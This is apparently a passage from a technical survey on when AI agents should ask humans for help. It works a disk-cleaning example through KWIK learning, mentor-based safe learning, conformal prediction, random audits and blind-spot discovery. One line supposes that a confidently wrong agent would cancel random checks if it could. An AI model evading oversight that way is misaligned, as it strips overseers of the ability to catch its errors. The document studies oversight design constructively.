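Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent decides whether to defer by weighing its models of the world, so it doesn't defer if it is confident enough in a mistake. A different approach doesn't use the agent's confidence. The agent records the cases on which someone has helped it, and asks whenever a new case is too far from all of them. Cases it handled without help don't count. The disk-cleaning agent may have deleted 500 similar folders without asking, but nobody told it that those deletions were right.

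### Accurate or "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) gave an early formal version of this idea in *Knows What It Knows*, and called it KWIK learning after the title's initials. An adversary chooses a series of inputs. For each one, the learner must either predict the output to within ε or reply "I don't know" and then observe the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the chance of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run is.

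In their example, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Three numbers describe each edge of a path, and the cost of crossing the edge is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0. The agent knows the three numbers for every edge but not the weights, and it learns an edge's cost only by crossing it.

| Path | Edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were 1, 1, 1 |
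|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four (1, 1, 1), two (0, 0, 1) | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four (1, 1, 1), one (1, 0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four (1, 1, 1), one (0, 1, 1), one (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |

(The paper also gives the bottom path's cost as 15, which is a slip.)

The agent first takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges, and finds that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit both observations exactly, but an agent that adopts them will always take the middle path and never see evidence against them.

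A KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. Since (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), it must cost 2 whatever the weights are, so the bottom path must cost 14. No combination of the observed edges gives (0, 0, 1), so its cost could be anything. The learner therefore tries the top path and finds it is the cheapest. If each edge is described by d numbers, the learner takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

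If there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, the learner can predict whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and say "I don't know" whenever they differ. Each such reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses there are at most N − 1 replies. Suppose an owner needs any folder that contains one particular type of file, unless it also contains a second type that marks it as backed up. With ten file types there are 90 possible pairs, so the agent asks at most 89 questions. Memorising the answer for every combination of file types could take 1,024. (Li and colleagues' own version has a bar with one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its patrons.)

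A hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion makes the learner ask just as a likely one does, until an answer rules it out. But if all of an agent's hypotheses imply that the folder is disposable, the agent deletes it without asking. Li and colleagues assume that the truth is among the hypotheses and leave the case where it isn't as an open problem.

Forbidding all mistakes can also require a huge number of questions. Suppose each folder has 40 yes-or-no features, and owners need exactly those folders that have every feature on some unknown list. A learner that guesses "disposable" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes if it is told about each one. A KWIK learner may need on the order of a million questions. At the folder's payoffs, 41 wrongful deletions lose 41,000 and a million questions lose a million, so the KWIK learner does much worse. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know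 Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) analyse learners that accept a limited number of mistakes in return for fewer "I don't know" replies.

Noise increases the number of observations needed. Li and colleagues' method uses about 1.8 million observations to estimate, to within 0.001 and with 95 percent confidence, how often owners need a kind of folder. A method designed for rare events could use far fewer, since 3,000 disposable folders in a row would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that owners need that kind at a rate below 0.001.

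### Learning from what the mentor did nearby

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) allows the agent to take small risks and uses distance to keep them small. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input, a point in n-dimensional space. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action that the mentor's own policy would take. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T rounds. In real life, people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, so the agent never observes a payoff and can learn only from the mentor.

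Regret here compares the agent with the mentor instead of with the best action. Plaut and colleagues want both the agent's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Most learning theory requires only that average regret approach zero, which permits any number of catastrophes as long as they become rare enough.

To apply the mentor's answers to new inputs, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

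|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, μ is the payoff, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′, and L is a constant. If the agent faces x and copies what the mentor did for x′, it raises the risk by at most L times this distance. For example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place probably is too.

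Suppose the catastrophe is a wrongful deletion and L is 1. If the owner deleted a folder at a distance of 0.001 from this one, deleting this one adds at most 0.001 to the risk. With 1000 at stake, that is an expected loss of at most 1, which equals the question cost. At greater distances, a question may be worth asking, and the agent can tell this without using p.

The mentor's answer is also an action, so the agent can follow it without having thought of the reason for it. An agent that recognises only caches, build leftovers and duplicates would still ask about a folder far from any it had asked about before, and if the owner left the folder alone, the agent would too.

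### Why a mentor and a distance are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1. Regret here is best read as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's, so a regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause one.

In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the opponent divides that range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's edges and slightly risky in between, with a risk that peaks at L/2 divided by the number of sections. The safe action varies from section to section without a pattern, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

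Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question, so the agent has to guess on the roughly 900,000 inputs that fall in them, and it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 of them the agent has about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe. For the argument to work, the number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong in every round would have at least a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

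The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance. The agent still fails because the mentor's policy can switch between actions in any pattern, and more often as T grows.

### Hedge, random questions and distant inputs

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The class of policies of the form "delete the folder if it is older than some number of months" has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it deletes the newer of two folders and keeps the older. The agent can succeed if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are reasonably spread out. It can also succeed when an adversary chooses the inputs freely, provided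 that a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.

The agent gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In each round it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor at random. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that the policy proposes.
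3. It looks through its record for the nearest input at which the mentor chose that same action. If that input is farther away than a set distance, the agent asks, follows the mentor's answer and adds it to the record.
4. If the input is near enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

In the third step, the distance depends on the action. If the owner left all the folders near this one alone, the agent can't delete it without asking.

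Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits the extra risk of each departure to L times the set distance, so total regret is at most the product of these two limits. With suitable settings, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives these quantities for a million rounds.

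| Dimensions | Set distance | Random questions | Questions about distant inputs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 250,000 | 63,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 530,000 | 280,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 720,000 | 520,000 | 0.52 |

In one dimension, the agent asks about one input in ten at random and about one in a hundred because the input is unfamiliar. It learns the mentor's policy from the random questions. In ten dimensions, it would need an enormous number of recorded points to have one near every possible input, so it asks about most inputs and still has only a weak guarantee.

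### When actions have lasting effects

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs that the agent encounters. So it would not penalize an agent for getting into a terrible situation, as long as the agent then acted as the mentor would.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) removes this gap. It studies Markov decision processes in which some states cannot be left, and compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the agent immediately falls into a trap like the one in Kosoy's example and the mentor avoids it, the agent's regret is close to T, however well it acts afterwards.

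A similar algorithm works here too. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee against catastrophe holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof therefore chooses payoffs that represent the chance of moving to particular states. If the agent's total payoff shortfall is small for all such choices, it visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. Its shortfall in reward over T rounds is then at most about T times that total.

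Both total regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is about 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can handle infinitely many states and doesn't need to update probabilities over hypotheses. But Kosoy's agent can eventually do as well as possible even if its advisor often chooses poorly, while this one is guaranteed only to nearly match its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect collecting examples in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

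### Abstaining without a mentor

An agent with no mentor available can still decline to act on unfamiliar inputs. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the agent either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well at one central point, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent observes a noisy reward only when it follows the policy, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

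Two theorems show the need for caution and its limits. If the average distance of inputs from the centre is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is at a large distance T from the centre, no agent can keep its regret growing more slowly than T, because it can't tell a world where acting always earns 1 from one where acting is ruinous without trying it.

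Liaw and Plaut's agent always abstains at distances greater than about ln T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that is 13.8. The agent divides the region within this distance into small boxes and acts in each box until the results show that acting there does harm. Its regret is the sum of two terms. The first grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, and the second is the expected number of inputs outside the region. If the chance of an input beyond distance r is 1/r, about 7 percent of a million inputs lie outside.

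Suppose the disk-cleaning agent uses this method, with the folder's payoffs divided by 10, so that a wrongful deletion has a reward of −100. If L is 1, any folder with a loss that large is more than 100 away from the centre, and the agent leaves it alone. If L is 10, such a folder could be just over 10 away. The radius of the region doesn't depend on L, so the agent would then delete the folder to find out what happens. The radius also grows with T, so an agent with a longer future takes larger risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, since a long enough future can make up for any single loss.

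The method also requires the agent to see the results of its actions, since without complaints every box inside the region looks safe.

### Familiar in the wrong features

All of these guarantees except KWIK learning's depend on how the agent measures distance. Suppose it compares folders by name, size and age, and two build folders are 0.001 apart. One holds compiler output, and the other holds the only copy of the data for a thesis. If the agent saw the owner delete the first folder and then deleted the second, catastrophe would be certain, so local generalisation can hold only if L is at least 1000. The regret bound is proportional to L, so it would rise from 0.01 to 10 even in one dimension, which guarantees almost nothing. If the two folders look identical to the agent, no value of L is large enough.

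Plaut and colleagues reply that the inputs can describe the agent's situation in any way. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good description would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. Nor does the agent need the description itself. It needs only the distance to the nearest recorded case, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs might supply. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but the detector still has to respond to whatever matters to the owner. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* assumes that it does so perfectly and notes that building such a detector is a major open problem. (How well existing detectors work is a matter for experiment.)

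Including every feature that could conceivably matter, as Milli and colleagues recommend for robots that infer preferences, would make this agent ask far more questions. Going from one feature to ten raises the number of random questions in a million rounds from 100,000 to 720,000 and makes the guarantee much weaker. An agent with too few features can treat the thesis data as compiler output, while one with too many asks about almost everything.

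The agent must also know the mentor's policy class. Suppose it considers only policies that delete folders above a certain age, but the owner also keeps old folders that contain tax records. No policy in the class fits all the owner's answers, so Hedge can no longer keep the number of departures low, and the theorem doesn't apply. The distance check still works, because it doesn't use the class. In one dimension with L equal to 1, each departure adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. Ten thousand departures would give a regret of up to 1, compared with about 0.01 in the table. A misspecified hypothesis space causes a much worse failure in KWIK learning, where the agent deletes the folder without asking and the loss has no limit.

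Finally, the mentor's policy has to stay the same. If the owner starts keeping research data in build folders in March, the answers from February remain in the record, so a new build folder still looks familiar and the distance check will not make the agent ask about it. The agent might ask at random anyway, since in one dimension it has a one-in-ten chance of asking about any folder, however familiar.

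## Questions triggered from outside the agent

A random question can expose a change that the distance check misses, such as the owner's switch in March to keeping research data in build folders. Such a question has an outside trigger, one that does not depend on the agent's beliefs. The random episodes in the Golden Handcuffs design work the same way.

### The case for an outside trigger

If two folders look identical to an agent, any rule based only on what the agent observes and believes must treat them the same way, even if one is disposable and the other holds a thesis. A random check is as likely to pick the thesis folder as any other. A confidently wrong agent would cancel such checks if it could, so someone else has to schedule them.

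Random checks also provide better evidence than questions the agent chooses itself. A random sample of all its decisions shows how often it is wrong overall, and this estimate remains valid even if all the agent's probabilities are wrong.

A defender of the standard theory can reply that a designer who orders random checks is calculating VOI herself, from a wider prior. Suppose the agent will handle 10,000 folders it is sure about, and she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that owners need a fifth of them. Thirty checks cost 30 in total. If owners do need that many, the checks will almost certainly reveal it, and asking about the remaining folders will then save about 199 each. By her estimate, the checks are worth nearly 20,000.

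This reply is fair, but it means the designer does the calculation instead of the agent, and she may not share the agent's error. She also doesn't need to know what the error is to use a random check, as long as someone can recognise a mistake when they see it. To widen the agent's prior, she would have to describe the missing possibility or invent the consequences of a catch-all hypothesis.

### Random audits

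In a random audit, a person checks a fixed share of the agent's decisions, picked by lot. Suppose a fraction e of all decisions are wrong. One audit misses the problem with probability 1 − e, and n independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

The approximation holds for small e, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is about −e.

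| Error rate | Audits needed | Decisions needed if 1 percent are audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | about 6 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 300 million |

The agent's confidence does not appear in the formula, so an agent with p = 0 needs no more audits than one with p = 0.0009.

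A few errors can reveal a blind spot if they involve similar cases. Suppose the agent mistakes the output of a certain laboratory program for build leftovers. One in 200 of the folders it deletes come from this program, and owners need a fifth of those, so its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000. An auditor who checks 3,000 deleted folders will find about three errors, which looks negligible. But suppose she sorts the folders into 200 equally common kinds and finds all three errors in the same kind. If errors were equally likely in every kind, this would happen only once in 40,000 times. She can then check 50 more folders from that program, find that owners need about ten of them, and stop the agent from deleting the rest without asking.

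The auditor has to act on the pattern herself, because a confidently wrong agent might explain away the three errors one by one.

Rare errors make auditing slow. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, describe a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the firm's classifier is right about 95 percent of pages of each type, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless, and about 1,000 of those pages will be false alarms. Some errors are discovered without an audit, as when a cardholder reports a fraudulent payment, but the firm will usually never hear about a hateful page that it passed.

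### Calibration on held-out cases

A designer can also use checked cases to decide how confident an agent must be before it acts alone. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this for robots that use a language model to plan, in a system called KnowNo. Someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

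1. The designers collect 400 scenarios and label the correct option in each.
2. They give each scenario a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. A confident error has a score close to 1.
3. They sort the scores and choose a cutoff. For a success rate of 85 percent, the basic method takes the 341st smallest.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If exactly one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

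If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. It therefore exceeds the cutoff at most 60 times in 401, which is just under 15 percent. (Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.)

This reasoning doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options whatever they contained, the system still reached its target by asking for help in 86 percent of scenarios instead of 67 percent. A robot arm sorting food, with a target of completing 75 percent of tasks, completed 74 percent and asked for help at 58 percent of steps. Without help it completed 38 percent of tasks.

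Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, later tested a small language model that directed a simulated robot around a grid. Before further training, the model was highly confident in a wrong action on every test problem, so to guarantee 95 percent success the robot had to keep all six possible actions and ask at every step. Ordinary training on the task reduced the asking to 12.7 percent of steps. Training that also penalised the model for keeping more than one action reduced it to 9.7 percent.

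Conformal prediction is only partly an outside trigger. The cutoff comes from labelled cases, but the agent's own probabilities determine which side of it each new case falls on. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent gives "leave" a probability of 0.0001 for every folder of a certain kind, and its designer wants a 95 percent success rate. With 400 labelled folders, the cutoff is the 381st smallest score. If at least 20 of the 400 are folders of this kind that owners needed, the cutoff rises to 0.9999, and the agent asks about every such folder. With only 19, if the agent did better on the rest, it asks about none of them.

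In the second case the agent meets its target but makes 19 wrongful deletions in 400 folders, at a loss of 19,000. The guarantee limits average error over cases like those in the calibration set, so all the permitted errors may fall in one blind spot. It also doesn't account for how harmful each error is. For a limit of one error in 1,000, the designer needs at least 999 labelled cases. With fewer, the method keeps every option and the agent always asks.

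### When the cases change

The guarantee no longer applies if new cases differ from the calibration set. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested this on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, using conformal cutoffs meant to miss at most 20 percent of the times when the robot needed help. One cutoff, calibrated on whether whole attempts succeeded, caught 76 percent of the steps where an expert judged that the robot needed help, but only 10 percent after they rearranged the objects and added unfamiliar ones. Another cutoff, calibrated on individual steps, still caught 75 percent after the change, but its classifications were right only about half the time both before and after.

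Some changes to an agent's environment do no harm. Wang and colleagues moved their robot from a grid of keys, balls and boxes to one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and it still succeeded in 98 percent of 80 tasks. But the new grid was smaller and the types of task were the same. A designer can't know beforehand whether a change will be harmless.

One remedy is to allow for a change of limited size. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) enlarge the cutoff to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. These distributions form another ambiguity set. To keep the distance small, they train a model to generate artificial calibration data for the conditions a vehicle observes, such as traffic density. This helps with changes that somebody has thought to measure, but the designer still has to choose the distance, as with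 the radius of a Kullback-Leibler ball.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to calibration cases whose prompts resemble the new one. On a multiple-choice benchmark, this kept the correct answer in the set more often than the standard method did when the subject changed. In the March example, though, the most similar cases would be February's build folders, which were all disposable, so the extra weight would reinforce the agent's mistake. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) keeps adjusting its cutoff as an expert occasionally provides new labels. That could correct the mistake if some of the labels covered March's build folders, which random audits could provide.

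*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a software agent's actions can alter its environment, and that its tools may change while its stored memory goes out of date. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), calibrating each step separately therefore gives no guarantee for a whole task. KnowNo partly addresses this by scoring each calibration task by its worst step, but new tasks must still come from the same source as the calibration tasks.

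### Searching for confident errors

Most random audits find nothing, so several researchers have searched for confident errors directly. Attenberg and colleagues made the search a game in which they paid online workers one cent for every five web pages submitted and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, so workers earned the most for errors that its own confidence would not have revealed.

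In the first versions of the game, workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had won, and they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. To fix these problems, Attenberg and colleagues showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately and created a separate task for finding hateful pages that it had missed.

For hate speech, 27 percent of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9 percent of pages in a random sample that deliberately included many on which the classifier was unsure. For adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 percent. The classifier had been 100 percent confident in a quarter of the errors the workers found. Many of these errors had features in common, which suggests that they came from whole areas the classifier had missed. The percentages for submitted pages measure how productive the workers'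 search was, and only a random sample can show how common the errors are.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of cases. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their method sorts confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A person labels one case from each group, and the method then repeatedly picks a group to sample next, favouring those with more errors found so far and more remaining uncertainty. The search soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs and sampled few white cats. On these images, it did better than labelling random cases, the least confident predictions, or the images least like the training data.

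The method depends on errors being concentrated in a few groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this concentration by entropy, which is lower when errors are more concentrated. Across four datasets, entropy was 32 to 37 percent lower than in random groups of the same sizes. They acknowledge that no method of this kind can beat a blind search if the available features can't separate the errors from other cases.

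*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. Its method learns simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and workers then look for exceptions to them. For the disk-cleaning agent, one rule might be "any folder called 'build' is disposable", and the owner could probably name an exception at once.

#### A separate model of the agent's blind spots

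*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) trains a second model to predict where an agent will go wrong. Its example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances, so it drives confidently past a real one. An oracle (a person or a better-equipped system) labels some of the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. The second model learns from these labels, and the agent asks for help wherever that model predicts a blind spot.

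A single unacceptable action establishes a blind spot, but no number of acceptable ones can rule it out, because another situation that looks the same to the agent may require a different action. The model can still generalise if blind spots tend to occur alongside features the agent observes. For example, the car may not recognise an ambulance, but it can see a large vehicle of an unusual colour.

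Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a version of the game FlappyBird in which flying high near copper pipes was dangerous and the agent couldn't tell copper from steel. The table gives the results for an oracle that flagged only serious mistakes.

| When the agent asked | Reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Model trained on demonstrations, with the oracle judging each action on which it and the agent differed | −373 | 5% |
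| Model trained on demonstrations, with every difference counted as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Model trained on corrections of the agent's own play | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent made up 58 percent of the difference between never asking and always asking, using 14 percent of the questions. With one kind of demonstration, it did worse than if it had never asked. An expert flies low from the start. The agent chose differently, but its choice was still harmless at that point, so the oracle marked it as acceptable and the agent went on to fly high.

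Labels from randomly chosen situations avoided this bias. In a second game, with the same kind of oracle, Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it identified blind spots in situations it had not seen. Models trained on random situations scored 0.70 and 0.83, compared with 0.52 for those trained on corrections and at most 0.27 for those trained on demonstrations. They note that people would not naturally give feedback on random situations, but a designer can arrange random audits to collect it.

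### Shared blind spots, rare harms and late audits

An audit exposes an error only if the auditor recognises it. If auditors recognise only half the errors of some kind, the designer needs twice as many audits to find as many, and if they recognise none, more audits don't help. When an agent wrongly deletes folders because it judges them by name, a colleague who also judges by name will approve the deletions. A second language model with similar training may be a poor auditor because it makes the same mistakes. Ren and colleagues and Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the person or oracle giving help is right. A crowd offers some protection because its members know different things. Attenberg and colleagues mention real cases of hate speech against dwarves and data miners, which the builders of a classifier could easily fail to consider.

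Sampling is also a weak defence against harms that must not happen even once. If a designer audits 1 percent of deletions before they happen, an audit has a 1 percent chance of catching the first wrongful one. On average, the first one caught is the hundredth, whatever the error rate, and the agent has lost 99,000 by then. She can reduce this loss by doing most of the auditing early. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, finding the first error takes an average of 1,000 audits, whether or not she spreads them out. If the owner has to approve every deletion until then, the owner finds the error before any folder is lost. The designer still needs to audit a small share of later deletions to catch changes like the one in March.

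If the audit comes after the deletion, the folder under review is lost as well, and there may be no record left of what it contained. Keeping deleted folders for 30 days would make it possible to restore one after a late audit or a complaint from its owner. An agent may be unable to undo an email or a payment, so a check on those actions has to come before it sends them.

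## Whether an agent's own signals can reveal an error its hypotheses leave out

Outside checks take up people's time, so it would be better if the agent could tell from its own records when to ask. A self-assessed trigger is a signal to ask, computed by the agent from its own observations and internal state. VOI is one such trigger, but the agent could also ask when its predictions fail, when several models disagree, or when an input looks unfamiliar. These other triggers don't use the agent's probability of being wrong, so they might work where VOI doesn't.

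### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose two worlds give the agent the same observations up to the moment it acts, but the folder is disposable in one and holds the only copy of a thesis in the other. The agent's internal state depends only on its design, its past observations and perhaps some random numbers. Any self-assessed trigger therefore makes the agent ask with the same probability, a, in both worlds.

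If the agent deletes the folder whenever it doesn't ask, its expected regret is a in the first world and a + 1000(1 − a) in the second. To bring the chance of deleting the thesis down to 1 percent, it has to ask 99 percent of the time, including when the folder is disposable and the question is unnecessary. More computing power or more careful introspection wouldn't help, because anything the agent computes comes out the same in both worlds. Belot (2013) mentions a similar case, in which someone has to work out from a series of tosses whether a coin favours heads or tails and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses can settle only the first question.

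Worlds that differ slightly are almost as hard to tell apart. Suppose 3 percent of needed folders contain a file name that never appears in disposable ones, and the rest look exactly like disposable folders. A trigger that makes the agent ask a question for 1 percent of disposable folders can then do so for at most 4 percent of needed ones.

The argument proves that no self-assessed trigger can separate such worlds, but asking in both may still be right. If owners need more than one in 1,000 of the folders that look like this, the agent should ask about all of them. The argument isn't a reason to prefer random audits either, since a lottery that picks 1 percent of deletions picks 1 percent in each world. The lottery's advantages are that the agent's confidence can't lower its rate, and that the person who answers may know something the agent can't observe. The argument doesn't show how often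 real errors are this well hidden.

### Where an error leaves a trace

| Where the trace is | Example | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| In data the agent already reads | Owners ask for one deleted folder in five back, and the agent reads their requests to forecast disk use | Comparing the agent's predictions with the data |
| Only in data the agent ignores | Owners complain to a help desk whose messages the agent never opens | Someone making the agent read the messages, or reading them for it |
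| Nowhere before the first harm | An owner keeps a thesis in a folder that looks like compiler output | A person who knows about the thesis |

An error's place in the table depends on the agent's design as well as on the error. Connecting the help desk's messages to the agent's log would move the second error to the first row. If the agent could open files instead of just reading their names, the thesis might stop looking like compiler output. The agent is unlikely to make either change by itself because, as the work on channelled attention found, its model implies that the extra data are useless.

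### Why updating can make a wrong model look certain

Bayes' rule may not expose the error even when the data the agent reads contains a trace of it. Suppose the agent considers only two rates at which owners need a kind of folder, 0.0001 and 0.0005, and thinks them equally likely. The true rate is 0.2. After 20 folders, 4 of them needed, the odds are about 620 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, and after 100 folders, 20 of them needed, they are about 92 trillion to 1. The agent is now nearly certain that the rate is 0.0005, but at that rate it values a question at only 0.5, so it keeps deleting.

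Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, analysed where beliefs go when the truth is not among the hypotheses. In the long run, the posterior (the agent's probabilities after updating) stays within a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. This set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. In the version that Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give, the posterior probability of a hypothesis θ after n observations is roughly proportional to

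P(θ) · exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

where P(θ) is its prior probability, d(θ) is its divergence from the truth, and d* is the smallest divergence of any hypothesis the agent considers. For the folders, the divergence is 1.34 nats for the lower rate and 1.02 for the higher one. The difference is 0.32, so each new folder multiplies the odds by about 1.4 on average.

How fast the agent becomes certain depends only on the difference between the two divergences. If both hypotheses were much further from the truth but their divergences still differed by 0.32 nats, the agent would become certain just as fast. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* makes the same point about the Bayes factor, the ratio by which data change the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that owners need exactly one folder in 10,000, and the other is that they need fewer, with every lower rate equally likely.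 If owners turn out to need all of the next 20 folders, the data favour the first hypothesis by 21 to 1, although both hypotheses fit the data very badly.

Berk showed that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge to any one of them. Even so, an agent can be nearly certain of one of them after a given number of observations. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) calculates how often this happens when someone tosses a fair coin and considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the person assigns one of these wrong hypotheses a probability above 99 percent in 73 percent of data sets. After a million tosses, the person does so in more than 99 percent of data sets.

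If the hypotheses are 42 and 60 percent, the first is closer to the truth, and its probability eventually approaches 100 percent. But after 1,000 tosses, the second has a probability above 99 percent in about 15 percent of data sets. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists often get probabilities near 100 percent for evolutionary trees that contradict one another. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same overconfidence in well-known applications from macroeconomics and neuroscience.

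A concentrated posterior can be informative even when the true model is missing. In a simulation of brain circuits, *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* removed the true model from the list of candidates. The probability then concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, and the models left with no probability were almost all among the least similar to the true one. This helps a scientist who wants to discard poor candidates, but not the disk-cleaning agent, which would delete the folder even if it believed only the better of its two hypotheses.

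### Testing the whole model

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that Bayesians should test their models against data as well as update them. They compare the statistician to an employer who has to supervise an employee, an idealised Bayesian agent. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but the statistician knows that all of them are probably false. For the agent, they write, the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known", so the statistician has to step outside the model to check it.

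Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the data in the usual way.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one.
3. Choose a test statistic, a number that summarises some feature of the data.
4. Find how often the simulated data are at least as extreme on that statistic as the real data. This share is the p-value, and a very low one means that the model can't account for what happened.

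Suppose the statistic is how many of the 20 folders their owners needed. At the fitted rate of about 0.0005, 99 percent of simulated data sets contain no needed folders. The real data contain four, and the probability of four or more under the model is about three in ten billion. An agent that asks whenever its p-value falls below, say, one in 1,000 would stop deleting these folders and ask.

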